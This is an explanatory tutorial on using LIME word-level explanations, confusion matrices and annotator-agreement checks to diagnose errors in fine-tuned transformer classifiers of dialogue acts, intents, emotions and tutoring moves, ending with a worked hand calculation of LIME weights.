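# Using LIME to diagnose errors in transformer classifiers of conversation

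## Fine-tuned classifiers, conversational categories and word-level explanations

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains individual predictions of a classifier. For text, it gives each word of the input a weight. A positive weight means the word's presence raises the score of a chosen category, and a negative weight means it lowers that score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME as a way for people to judge whether to trust a classifier. Developers also use it to investigate a classifier's mistakes.

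A conversation classifier assigns each utterance, which is one speaker's turn or part of a turn, to a category from a fixed list. Many errors are confusions between similar categories. A classifier of tutoring talk may output "hint" where the gold label, the category that human annotators chose, is "strategy", and an emotion classifier may mistake disgust for anger. Unlike an accuracy figure, LIME's word weights give a first clue to the cause of an error, because they suggest which words pushed the score towards the wrong category.

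### From utterance to category

The classifiers are transformers, neural networks that represent each piece of a text as a vector (a list of numbers) and adjust each vector based on the others. BERT and its close variant RoBERTa are common choices.

A tokenizer first cuts the utterance into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's has about 30,000 entries, so common words stay whole and rarer ones break into pieces. The tokenizer also puts a special marker at the front. The network then passes the tokens through its layers, twelve of them in RoBERTa-base, and produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token. Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding*, let the marker's vector from the last layer stand for the whole utterance, which is a common arrangement. A final layer, the classification head, multiplies that vector by a table of learned numbers and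 adds a constant for each category. The result is one raw score per category, the logit. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of category $c$, and the sum runs over all categories. Suppose a tutor's utterance has logits of 2.0 for "hint", 1.5 for "strategy" and −1.0 for "question". Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03, so the classifier outputs "hint". Because the probabilities must add up to one, the probability of "hint" can rise when another logit falls, even if its own logit doesn't change. The difference between two logits doesn't depend on the other logits. For "hint" and "strategy", it equals $\ln(p_{\text{hint}}/p_{\text{strategy}})$, which is 0.5 in this example.

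The network's weights come from two rounds of training. In pretraining, BERT learns mainly to fill in masked words in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers add the classification head and continue training on labelled utterances, which adjusts the head and the layers beneath it together.

Noble and Maraev (2021), in *Large-scale text pre-training helps with dialogue act recognition...*, measured how much fine-tuning contributes. They used telephone conversations from the Switchboard corpus, with 42 categories. BERT turned each utterance into a vector, and a small recurrent network processed the vectors in order. With BERT frozen and only the rest trained, accuracy was 55.6%, and the model gave one of the two most common labels to 86% of utterances, although those labels make up 51% of the data. With BERT fine-tuned as well, accuracy rose to 76.6% and that share fell to 59%.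 A BERT that started from random weights, without pretraining, still reached 73.8% once trained on the labels. Much of what a fine-tuned classifier relies on therefore comes from its labelled examples, including their accidental regularities.

### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix lays out a classifier's mistakes by setting gold labels against predicted ones. Suppose that a classifier labels 100 tutor utterances as follows:

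| Gold label | Predicted question | Predicted hint | Predicted strategy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 66 | 3 | 1 | 70 |
| Hint | 4 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| Strategy | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The diagonal holds the correct predictions, 82 in all, so accuracy is 82%. Precision is the share of a category's predictions that are right: the classifier output "strategy" nine times and was right four times, a precision of 0.44. Recall is the share of a category's true members that the classifier found, here four out of ten, or 0.40. F1 is their harmonic mean:

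$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F1 score is 0.42 for strategy, 0.59 for hint and 0.94 for question. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three, 0.65, so the ten strategies count as much as the seventy questions. The confusion matrix also shows a confusion pair, which is a gold label and the wrong label that often replaces it. Here, the classifier labelled six of the ten strategies as hints.

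Accuracy and macro-F1 can diverge sharply. Noble and Maraev's frozen model scored 21 points lower in accuracy than the fine-tuned one, but its macro-F1 was only 7.75%, compared with 36.75%, because it hardly ever predicted the rarer categories.

### The categories and why they are hard

Dialogue acts describe what a speaker does by speaking, such as stating, asking or acknowledging. Switchboard has 42, including a separate tag for backchannels, sounds such as "uh-huh" that show someone is listening. DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, has four: inform, question, directive and commissive (accepting or rejecting a request or offer).

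Intents describe what a user wants from a service. BANKING77 sorts more than 13,000 queries from bank customers into 77 intents. Keywords reveal some intents, such as questions about exchange rates, as *RuleChef* (2026) points out. Others, such as questions about a beneficiary the bank does not allow, are harder to identify.

Emotion sets are smaller. DailyDialog has anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral.

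The finest distinctions between conversational categories come from professional talk. *Using Transformers to Provide Teachers with Personalized Feedback on their Classroom Discourse* (Suresh, Jacobs and colleagues, 2021) classifies teachers' sentences into six "talk moves" or none. Two of the six are restating, which repeats a student's words exactly, and revoicing, which adds to or changes them. In counselling, the MITI coding scheme separates "persuade" from "persuade with permission". *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) defines the second as guidance that seeks permission or stresses the client's autonomy.

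Such labels are hard to predict partly because many utterances are very short, and a "yeah" or an "okay" can express different emotions in different conversations. Telling restating from revoicing also requires the student's sentence, so Suresh and colleagues joined each teacher sentence to the student sentence just before it. The surrounding conversation helps with some tasks much more than others. Ghosal and colleagues compared RoBERTa on isolated utterances with a version that also processed the rest of the dialogue. They scored both by weighted F1, in which each category counts in proportion to its size. The surrounding dialogue raised the score from 54.1% to 64.1% on emotions in acted conversations and from 85.7% to 95.6% on intents in travel and restaurant booking. It added less than a point on the replies of people being persuaded to donate to charity.

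Rare categories are a further difficulty. About 83% of DailyDialog's utterances have the emotion label "neutral". Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa on ATIS, a set of flight enquiries in which one intent covers about 71% of the test utterances. The model's accuracy was 95.9%, but its macro-F1 was only 63.1%.

Then there is overlap of meaning. Sultan, Fadi and colleagues (2026), in *PedagoSense*, fine-tuned BERT-large on eight tutoring strategies. Average accuracy was 88% for "ask question" but about 27% for both "provide hint" and "provide strategy". When they went through their dataset of 677 conversations for a related task, they found that those two labels were often interchangeable. A classifier that "confuses" interchangeable labels may have no faulty word to find. But close categories need not be vague. With a detailed manual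 and long training, the two annotators who worked for Suresh and colleagues reached a Cohen's kappa above 0.90 on every talk move. (Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, with 1 as the maximum.)

### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted language models

The alternative to fine-tuning is to give a general-purpose language model the category definitions and the utterance, and ask it for a label. This has already replaced trained classifiers in some research on conversation. The 2026 counselling study assigns its MITI codes by prompting GPT-5.2, and *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) prompts a model to label moves in an argument.

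Rodrigues and Vas compared the two approaches, giving Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, only the list of labels. On ATIS, the fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 95.9% and Claude 84.1%. On CLINC150, which has 150 intents, the two were level (89.1% and 88.5%). Claude was much better at recognising requests that fit none of the intents, with a recall of 85.6% against 58.1%. On a new set of intents, Claude was about 94% accurate, while RoBERTa scored zero because it could not output a label it had never trained on. The researchers acknowledge that adding examples to the prompt would probably narrow the gap on ATIS. So prompting makes sense where the categories keep changing or labelled data is scarce, and fine-tuning where the categories are stable and the examples plentiful. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes an example of the second case, a bank assistant whose developers used about 100,000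 examples to fine-tune the intent classifier that routes customers' requests.

Fine-tuning also seems to have an advantage where labels follow a specialised coding manual. For talk moves, the best model of Suresh and colleagues, a RoBERTa-large, reached an F1 of 0.793. In *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025) prompted six leading models of that year with the same scheme. The best was Claude 4.5 Opus, which reached an F1 of 0.61 with every example from the manual in its prompt. Its kappa was 0.71 for restating but 0.31 for revoicing. The test samples differ, so the gap between the two F1 scores is only approximate. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) still uses a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to detect tutors' moves. Other tutoring schemes suit prompting better. In *Automated Classification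 of Tutors' Dialogue Acts Using Generative AI*, He and Xu (2025) used a scheme with only four main categories, and GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 80% of tutor replies.

LIME has a classifier score many altered copies of one utterance, so the kind of score the classifier returns and its speed both matter. Valdes Gonzalez (2026) notes in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* that fine-tuned encoders expose logits and probabilities, while commercial language models typically return just a label or a score that users cannot compare across providers. Rodrigues and Vas measured a median of 2.4 milliseconds per prediction for RoBERTa and 981 for Claude. With 5,000 altered copies, the number Ribeiro and colleagues used in a timing example, one explanation would take about 12 seconds with RoBERTa and 82 minutes with Claude if the requests ran one after another.

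### Explaining a prediction word by word

Word weights are a form of feature attribution, an explanation that divides the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input. LIME's attributions are local, meaning that they describe how the classifier behaves on one utterance and variations of it. A global explanation would describe its behaviour on all inputs. The two can disagree, since a word that matters across a dataset may have no effect on the prediction for a particular utterance, and vice versa.

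An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the classifier relied on, and plausible if it matches what people would point to. Suppose a classifier labels "What could you try next?" a hint only because of the question mark. An explanation that highlights "try" is plausible but unfaithful. This combination is dangerous for someone looking for errors, because the explanation gives them no reason to check further.

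The faithfulness of an explanation is hard to check because the classifier's true reasons are usually unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews using at most ten words from any one review, so they knew which words each classifier relied on. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. For a transformer, however, no such list of words is available to check against.

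### The newsgroup classifier and the first user studies

The best-known example in the 2016 paper is a classifier that sorts messages from internet newsgroups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME showed that it depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which belong to the message headers and have no connection with either belief. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Such words are shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training data but are not part of what the category means. The held-out messages contained the same shortcuts, so the problem did not lower the measured accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which participants looked through many errors on these data without noticing the problem.

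In this case the explanation was useful because it was clearly implausible, since the word "Posting" is not evidence of atheism. The words in a tutor's hint are rarely so obviously irrelevant, so their weights are harder to judge.

In the first of three experiments with people, the researchers collected 819 new web pages for each class in the religion task and trained a second classifier on data they had cleaned by hand. The original classifier scored 94.0% on the newsgroup test and 57.3% on the new pages, while the second scored 88.6% and 69.0%. The classifier with the higher test accuracy was therefore the worse one on the new pages. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning compared the classifiers' explanations of six messages, with up to six words highlighted in each, and most chose the better classifier. They also did well with explanations from a cruder method, which removes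 the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes, but they did better with LIME.

In the second experiment, crowd workers marked words that the original classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work in total and removed about 200 words in the more successful version. Accuracy on the new web pages improved, although the workers did not know those pages existed.

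The third used images. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Some of that change may have come from seeing the same pictures a second time.

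## Finding the errors and checking the labels

LIME explains one prediction at a time, so the user must first choose which predictions to explain. A handful of errors chosen because they look odd may have nothing in common. Some may not be the classifier's mistakes, because the gold label is wrong or two labels fit the utterance equally well. LIME's word weights do not reveal either labeling problem, so it makes sense to check the labels before computing the weights.

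### Scores per category and confusion pairs

Precision and recall for each category show whether the classifier tends to miss that category or over-predict it. Pereira, Moniz and Carvalho (2026), in *Fuzzy Fingerprinting Encoder Pre-trained Language Models for Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on DailyDialog and on MELD, a set of about 13,000 utterances from the sitcom *Friends*. On DailyDialog, disgust had a precision of 49% but a recall of 25%, and the disgust row of the confusion matrix shows which labels the classifier gave the utterances it missed. Surprise had a higher recall (56%) than precision (48%), so the column to check is the one for surprise predictions, which shows the true labels of the utterances wrongly classified as surprise.

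Pereira and colleagues averaged these figures over five training runs with different random seeds because macro-F1 can vary between runs by as much as the improvements that researchers report. A confusion pair with few errors may therefore appear in only one run, and retraining with another seed shows whether it persists.

Confusion pairs can be ranked by the number of errors or by the share of the gold category misclassified in that way. In the tutoring example above, the six strategies labelled as hints rank first by both measures. The rankings differ when one category is much more common than the others. The DailyDialog classifier missed about 8% of neutral utterances, which is a good result, but neutral is so common that these errors outnumber all the disgust utterances in the dataset by roughly twenty to one. Ranking by count alone would put disgust errors far down the list. The two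 directions of a pair also need separate entries, since strategies labelled as hints and hints labelled as strategies may have different causes.

When a classifier has many categories, even its most frequent confusion can account for very few errors. *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes SemLa, a tool for browsing pairs of confused labels that was developed with six language-processing specialists. SemLa lists the pairs in a sortable table, and clicking on a pair displays the utterances and characteristic words of both labels on a map. For a BERT fine-tuned on BANKING77, the most frequent confusion accounted for three errors in 3,080 test utterances. In each, the classifier labelled a request for a spare card as a question about the charge for topping up by card.

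Three errors are too few to establish a pattern, so the researchers compared all utterances that the classifier had labelled as top-up charges with all those that had that gold label. The word "card" was more common in the first group, while "top" and "up" were less common, which suggested that the classifier associated "card" too strongly with this intent. On CLINC150, the most frequent confusion was between vaccines and cancelling a reservation, which seem unrelated. All the misclassified utterances in that group contained the word "cuba". No cancellation request in the data mentioned Cuba, but several named other countries. A hypothesis about the cause based on word counts like these still needs testing.

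### Sampling errors and comparison cases

Suppose that one cause lies behind a fraction $q$ of a pair's errors. A random sample of $n$ errors misses it entirely with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

If a cause accounts for 20% of the errors, a sample of five misses it with probability $0.8^5$, about 33%, and a sample of twenty misses it about 1% of the time. Recognising a pattern usually takes at least two examples, and the chance of drawing that many is 26% with five errors and 93% with twenty. Rarer causes need larger samples, since a sample of twenty has a 12% chance of missing a cause that accounts for 10% of the errors. If a pair has fewer than twenty errors, it is best to read them all.

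The formula assumes that the errors are drawn at random. One of the specialists who tried SemLa liked to filter errors by the classifier's confidence, which is a quick way to find striking cases. But high-confidence errors may have different causes from low-confidence ones, so they are a poor guide to how common a cause is. The errors should also come from a development set, so that the test set remains untouched for measuring whether a repair worked.

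Each sample of errors needs a comparison set of correctly classified utterances from the same two categories. For strategies that the classifier labelled as hints, this set contains strategies and hints that it classified correctly. A word with a large weight in the errors does not by itself explain them if its weight is equally large in the correctly classified strategies.

Reading only a classifier's errors can give a misleading picture of where it fails most often. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) read 300 misclassified utterances from three datasets and identified four main sources of confusion: negations, exclamations, interjections such as "ugh", and short replies. They then used simple rules to tag every test utterance and computed how often the models failed on each type. Of the types compared, negations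 and exclamations had the highest error rates on DailyDialog, at around 45–50%, and short replies had the lowest. Short replies probably stood out among the errors because they are common throughout the data; in MELD, about 42% of utterances have fewer than five words.

The result for exclamations also needs a comparison within emotion categories. Exclamation marks are presumably more common in emotional utterances, on which the models did much worse than on neutral ones, so some of the high error rate may come from the mix of emotions rather than the punctuation. Comparing angry utterances that the classifier got wrong with those it got right would remove the effect of that mix.

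### Measuring agreement with kappa

Whether an error is really an error depends on the gold label, and the usual evidence about gold labels is how well annotators agree. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because two people who label at random will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of utterances on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each assigned labels at random but kept their own label frequencies. Suppose one annotator calls 60 of 100 tutor utterances hints and 40 strategies, the other calls 70 hints and 30 strategies, and they agree on 70 utterances. Chance agreement is $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$, so kappa is $0.16/0.46$, or about 0.35. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators.

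Kappa is harder to interpret when one category dominates. If two annotators each label 90% of utterances neutral and the rest emotional, chance agreement is 82%. Actual agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44.

Agreement also varies with how distinct the categories are. In *Human-Guided Reasoning with Large Language Models for Vietnamese Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), three annotators who sorted recordings into angry, calm and panicked reached an agreement of 0.86. In *Emotion Transcription in Conversation* (2026), where annotators assigned emotions to written descriptions of how speakers felt, agreement was 0.53 both overall and for anger, but 0.23 for disgust. Agreement for each category is worth comparing with the classifier's F1 for that category. A low F1 suggests a problem with the labels if agreement is also low, and with the classifier if agreement is high.

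### The re-annotation of four emotion datasets

The second part of the study by Ben Khalifa and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on emotion labels. They took 200 utterances from each of four datasets: MELD, DailyDialog, EmoryNLP (also from *Friends*) and IEMOCAP (dialogues performed by actors). Four new annotators each chose one emotion per utterance from the dataset's list. The researchers treated the original gold labels as a fifth annotator, computed Cohen's kappa for every pair of annotators and averaged the results.

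| Dataset | Emotion labels | Neutral utterances in the dataset | Average kappa | Model accuracy if any annotator's label counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | 7 | 48% | 0.43 | 79–93% |
| EmoryNLP | 7 | 30% | 0.14 | 74–93% |
| DailyDialog | 7 | 83% | 0.29 | 81–97% |
| IEMOCAP | 6 | 23% | 0.27 | 70–88% |

At least four of the five annotations matched in only about 35% of cases, and most of those were neutral. For fear, disgust and sadness, typically no more than three matched. The researchers made sure that every emotion appeared in each sample, so the 35% does not apply directly to whole datasets. Fear makes up about 0.1% of DailyDialog, so a purely random sample of 200 utterances would probably contain none.

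The low figures agree with earlier reports on the datasets. *MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) reported a kappa of 0.43 for its annotators, and *Emotion Detection on TV Show Transcripts with Sequence-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zahiri and Choi, 2017) reported about 0.14 for EmoryNLP. The new study gives the same values to two decimals, which is remarkably close for fresh samples of 200.

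With a kappa this low, an error may mean only that the classifier disagreed with one annotator. Four crowd workers labelled each utterance in EmoryNLP. They split two against two on 15% of utterances, and on another 9% all four chose different emotions. In both cases, Zahiri and Choi used the label from the worker who had best matched the majority elsewhere, so the gold label for that 9% was chosen by only one of the four workers.

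Ben Khalifa and colleagues also looked for what caused the disagreement. They hand-coded 100 utterances per dataset for features such as whether the speaker's intent was clear and whether the utterance contained an explicit emotion word. A decision tree using these features predicted low, medium or high agreement with 84% accuracy on MELD and 58% on EmoryNLP, though the test sets were small, a quarter of the coded utterances. The ambiguous EmoryNLP utterances often had unclear or multiple intents and often lacked emotion words.

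The classifiers in this study were prompted language models, including versions of LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral, with no fine-tuning on the datasets, so they had not learned how each dataset's annotators tended to apply its labels. A fine-tuned classifier learns those habits, good and bad. The agreement figures describe the data, so they apply to any classifier, but the error rates for negations and exclamations may not hold for a fine-tuned BERT.

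### Labels that overlap

Careful annotators can still disagree if the definitions of two labels overlap, as Sultan and colleagues found for hints and strategies. One way to test for overlap is to remove a label and measure how the scores change.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* includes an ablation (a test that leaves out components). Its six labels for moves in an argument include "why", which challenges a claim and demands reasons, and "question", which neutrally asks for information or an opinion. The researchers tested three prompted models on 60 utterances, up to ten for each label. With all six labels, macro-F1 was about 0.60–0.62. For GPT-4o, the best of the three, macro-F1 rose to 0.76–0.78 without "why", 0.72–0.76 without "question", and 0.74–0.76 without either.

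A task with fewer labels is easier anyway, so a rise alone is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that removing the second label brought no further gain. If the scores of the other four labels stayed the same, these averages imply an F1 of about 0.33 for "why" and "question" when both were present, and about 0.85 for "question" after "why" was removed. The model could recognise questions but could not distinguish "why" from "question".

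The prompt may have contributed to these errors. One of its rules assigns every challenge that seeks justification to "why". Another assigns sentences containing the word "why" to that label and all other interrogatives to "question". A challenge such as "What evidence do you have for that?" is therefore a "why" under the first rule and a "question" under the second. The remedy is to rewrite the rules, since no word in the utterance causes the conflict. The researchers nevertheless kept both labels, because people used both moves in the debates. Their debating system also allows different replies to each, so merging them would have lost information the system needed.

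Labels can also overlap because an utterance or conversation does two things at once. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to sort conversations into "Asking", "Doing" and "Expressing", where "Expressing" means that users share feelings or reflections. One of the researchers then labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's output. For "Expressing", recall was 0.78 but precision was only 0.35, so the researcher had given a different label to about two thirds of the conversations that the model labelled "Expressing". The researchers attributed this to mixed conversations, such as one where someone describes a relationship at length and then asks for advice. Nearly all the expressive conversations they read contained some request.

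Another possible reason is that the model labelled each message, and the majority label became the label of the conversation, while the researcher judged the conversation as a whole. Several personal messages followed by one request could easily get different labels under the two procedures. Because only one person assigned the gold labels, the study cannot show how often a second person would have agreed with the model.

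### Separating bad labels from bad predictions

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources of disagreement over labels: ambiguous items, differing interpretations and simple mistakes. They object that machine learning research commonly treats all three as noise. Many researchers use the term "human label variation" for differences that are plausible and meaningful, as does *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025). Mistakes need correcting, but changing a label that reflects a legitimate difference of interpretation only replaces one defensible label with another.

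For a sample of errors, the most informative check is blind re-annotation. Several people label the utterances without seeing the gold label or the prediction, and correctly classified utterances are mixed in so that they cannot guess which ones the classifier got wrong. Their choices suggest what to do next:

| New annotators' choice | Likely problem | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the gold label | The classifier | Explain the prediction with LIME |
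| Mostly the predicted label | The gold label | Correct it and look for similar cases in the training data |
| Split between the two | Overlapping labels or an ambiguous utterance | Accept both, or revise the definitions |
| Mostly a third label | Both the label and the classifier | Correct the label, then explain the error against it |

The new annotators need the same information as those who assigned the labels. Poria and colleagues built MELD by relabelling an earlier dataset whose annotators had read only transcripts. MELD's annotators could also watch the video, and they relabelled "This guy fell asleep!" as anger because the speaker's face and voice showed it. Someone checking MELD from the text alone might mistake that label for an error and replace it with a wrong one.

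A quicker variant gives annotators only two labels to choose from. Pereira and colleagues collected the 69 DailyDialog utterances on which their standard classifier and a modified version disagreed, and asked three experts to choose between the two outputs. The experts preferred the modified version's label in 59% of cases, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.47. This is weak evidence that the modified version is better, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time if neither classifier were better. A forced choice also hides cases in which neither label fits or both do.

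Merging two labels tests whether the distinction between them is the main source of errors. In the tutoring example, treating hints and strategies as one category raises accuracy from 82% to 92%. But merging labels in existing predictions can never lower accuracy, so the gain should be compared with a baseline. When Zahiri and Choi grouped seven emotions into positive, negative and neutral, their best accuracy rose from 37.9% to 54%, but the accuracy of always guessing the most common label would also have risen, from about 30% to 40%. Human agreement is a better comparison. If people can reliably separate two labels and the classifier cannot, merging them hides a fault in the classifier.

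Tools for detecting label errors reduce the number of utterances that people must recheck. A simple one splits the data into parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the others. People then start with the utterances whose gold label received a very low probability. Other methods track how each example's scores change during training. *EVADE* (2025) uses a language model to generate and validate explanations to find label errors in data for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

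Ben Khalifa and colleagues propose a related check for emotions. A language model is given the utterance, its context and one candidate emotion, and classifies that emotion as plausible or not. If both the gold label and the prediction are classified as plausible, the case is probably ambiguous. Agreement with the human annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.32 to 0.67 depending on the model and dataset, which is enough for sorting cases but not for a final decision. Tools that rely on a classifier's scores have a more basic weakness. They flag utterances on which the classifier and the label disagree, but they can't distinguish a wrong label from a classifier error caused by a shortcut, so a person still has to decide which is wrong.

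### Reasons not to blame the labels too quickly

Disagreement among annotators can explain only some of a model's apparent errors. Ben Khalifa and colleagues conclude that many such errors reflect real ambiguity. They tested eight prompted models under a rule that accepts any label chosen by at least one annotator, and accuracy rose to between 70% and 97%. This rule is very lenient, because if five annotations include three different emotions out of seven, a random guess is right 43% of the time. Even so, the models continued to miss fear and disgust, mostly predicting more common emotions that no annotator had chosen.

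Fine-tuning provides further evidence that the labels are not just noise. On DailyDialog, the prompted models had an F1 of 0.12–0.16 for fear, while the fine-tuned RoBERTa of Pereira and colleagues reached 0.39 on the same labels. Fear is rare, so this comparison rests on few utterances. But a classifier cannot learn to predict purely random labels on new utterances, so the annotators must have applied "fear" with some consistency. Closely related categories can also be clear. The trained annotators of Suresh and colleagues agreed almost perfectly on restating and revoicing.

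Knowing the prediction can also sway a checker's judgement of the label. Pereira and colleagues discuss the sentence "You still have not given me those files I've asked you for". Its gold label is "neutral", but their modified classifier labelled it as anger. Anger seems reasonable once suggested. However, the researchers allow that the original annotator may have known something that the sentence does not show.

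Checking only the errors biases the classifier's score upwards, because corrections in its favour raise the score while wrong gold labels that it matched go unnoticed. This is a particular problem for a fine-tuned classifier, which can learn a systematic labelling mistake from the training data and repeat it on the test set, where it counts as correct. Relabelling a random sample of the predictions that matched the gold labels, along with the errors, gives a fairer estimate.

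Finally, an utterance can have an ambiguous label and also expose a fault in the classifier. It may fit anger and disgust equally well, while the classifier chose anger because of an exclamation mark. Such cases are worth examining with LIME as a separate group. They cannot show that the classifier chose the wrong category, but LIME can reveal a shortcut that also causes errors on clearer utterances.

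## How LIME computes word weights

LIME treats the classifier as a black box that takes in text and returns scores. To explain one prediction, it removes words from the utterance at random, records how a category's score changes, and fits a linear model to the results. This linear model is called the surrogate model, and its coefficients are the word weights.

Suppose a student responds to a tutor's worked solution with "Great, why five?" The gold label is "question", but the classifier predicts "affirmation", giving it a probability of 0.60 and "question" 0.30. This invented example is small enough to work through by hand.

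### Making the perturbed texts

The official LIME package first lists the distinct words in the utterance, here "Great", "why" and "five". A repeated word is listed once, and by default LIME removes all its occurrences together. Punctuation is not on the list, so every perturbed text keeps its comma and question mark. For example, removing "Great" leaves ", why five?".

For each perturbed text, LIME picks the number of words to remove uniformly at random from 1 to $d$, where $d$ is the number of distinct words in the utterance. It then picks which words to remove, with every set of that size equally likely. A mask marks each word with a 1 if it was kept and a 0 if it was removed. With the words in their original order, the mask 011 represents the text without "Great". By default, LIME uses 5,000 texts, made up of the original utterance followed by 4,999 perturbed texts.

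LIME first draws how many words to remove and then which ones, so most perturbed texts of a long utterance differ a lot from the original. For an utterance with 20 distinct words, only about 250 of the 4,999 perturbed texts lack exactly one word, or 12 to 13 texts per word. Half lack more than ten words.

The classifier then gives every text a probability for each category, so one set of queries is enough to explain all the categories. LIME still fits a separate surrogate for each category.

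### Weighting them by distance

Texts that have lost many words say less about the original utterance, so LIME makes them count less in the fit. The weight of perturbed text $i$ is

$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad D_i = 1-\sqrt{1-\frac{s_i}{d}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the number of distinct words removed, and $\nu$ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. $D_i$ is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the text's mask and the original utterance's mask, which is all ones. Since the text's mask has $d-s_i$ ones, $D_i = 1-\sqrt{1-s_i/d}$. The package multiplies distances by 100 and uses a default width of 25, which corresponds to $\nu = 0.25$.

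Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) point out in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that a text's weight depends only on how many words LIME removed, not which ones. A text that has lost only "not" therefore counts as much as one that has lost only "the", even if the first now means the opposite of the original.

At the default kernel width, a text missing a fifth of its words has a weight of 0.91. The weight falls to 0.50 when half the words are missing, 0.09 when four fifths are missing and 0.0003 when all are missing. The kernel therefore gives little weight to the most damaged texts but still gives substantial weight to moderately damaged ones. For a long utterance, the texts lack about 30% of their words on a weighted average, so LIME's explanations are only loosely local. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and changing it can reverse the sign of a word's weight.

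### Fitting the surrogate model

LIME now has a mask, a score and a kernel weight for each text. It chooses the word weights that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j^2$$

In this formula:

- $n$ is the number of texts.
- $y_i$ is the classifier's score for text $i$ on the category being explained.
- $z_{ij}$ is 1 if text $i$ contains word $j$ and 0 if not.
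- $\beta_j$ is the weight of word $j$.
- $\beta_0$ is the intercept, the surrogate's prediction for a text with no words left.
- $\lambda$ controls a penalty on large weights.

The first part measures how badly the surrogate reproduces the classifier's scores, and the second pulls the word weights towards zero. This is ridge regression. The package sets $\lambda$ to 1, which has almost no effect when the first part sums over thousands of texts.

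For long utterances, LIME also selects which words to include, because a list of 40 weights is hard to read. Ribeiro and colleagues limited the number of words, chose them with Lasso (a regression whose penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero) and refitted the model on those words alone. The package uses a different method by default. According to the LIME documentation, an explanation contains up to ten words unless the user asks for another number. If the user asks for six or fewer, LIME adds words one at a time, each time choosing the word that most improves the fit. For larger numbers, it fits a model to all the words and keeps those with the largest weights. In either case, it then refits the model on the chosen words and lists them by absolute weight.

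*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes that LIME gives no guarantee about which words it keeps, and proposes a more careful way to choose them. This matters less for conversation than for documents, because many utterances have ten or fewer distinct words and LIME keeps them all. In longer utterances, LIME selects words separately for each category, so the lists for "question" and "affirmation" may contain different words.

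### The example by hand

With three words, there are only eight possible masks:

| Mask | Words left | Affirmation | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Great, why, five | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 110 | Great, why | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 101 | Great, five | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 100 | Great | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 011 | why, five | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 010 | why | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 001 | five | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 000 | none | 0.20 | 0.20 |

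Other categories take the remaining probability.

If all eight masks count equally and there is no penalty, the regression reduces to simple averages. Each word is present in four texts and absent from four, and every combination of the other words occurs equally often in both groups. A word's weight is therefore the mean score of the texts that contain it minus the mean score of those that don't. For "Great" and affirmation, the means are

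$$\frac{0.60+0.65+0.80+0.85}{4}=0.725 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.10+0.10+0.20+0.20}{4}=0.15$$

so the weight is +0.575. The same calculation gives −0.15 for "why" and −0.025 for "five". For question, the weights are −0.325 for "Great", +0.40 for "why" and +0.025 for "five".

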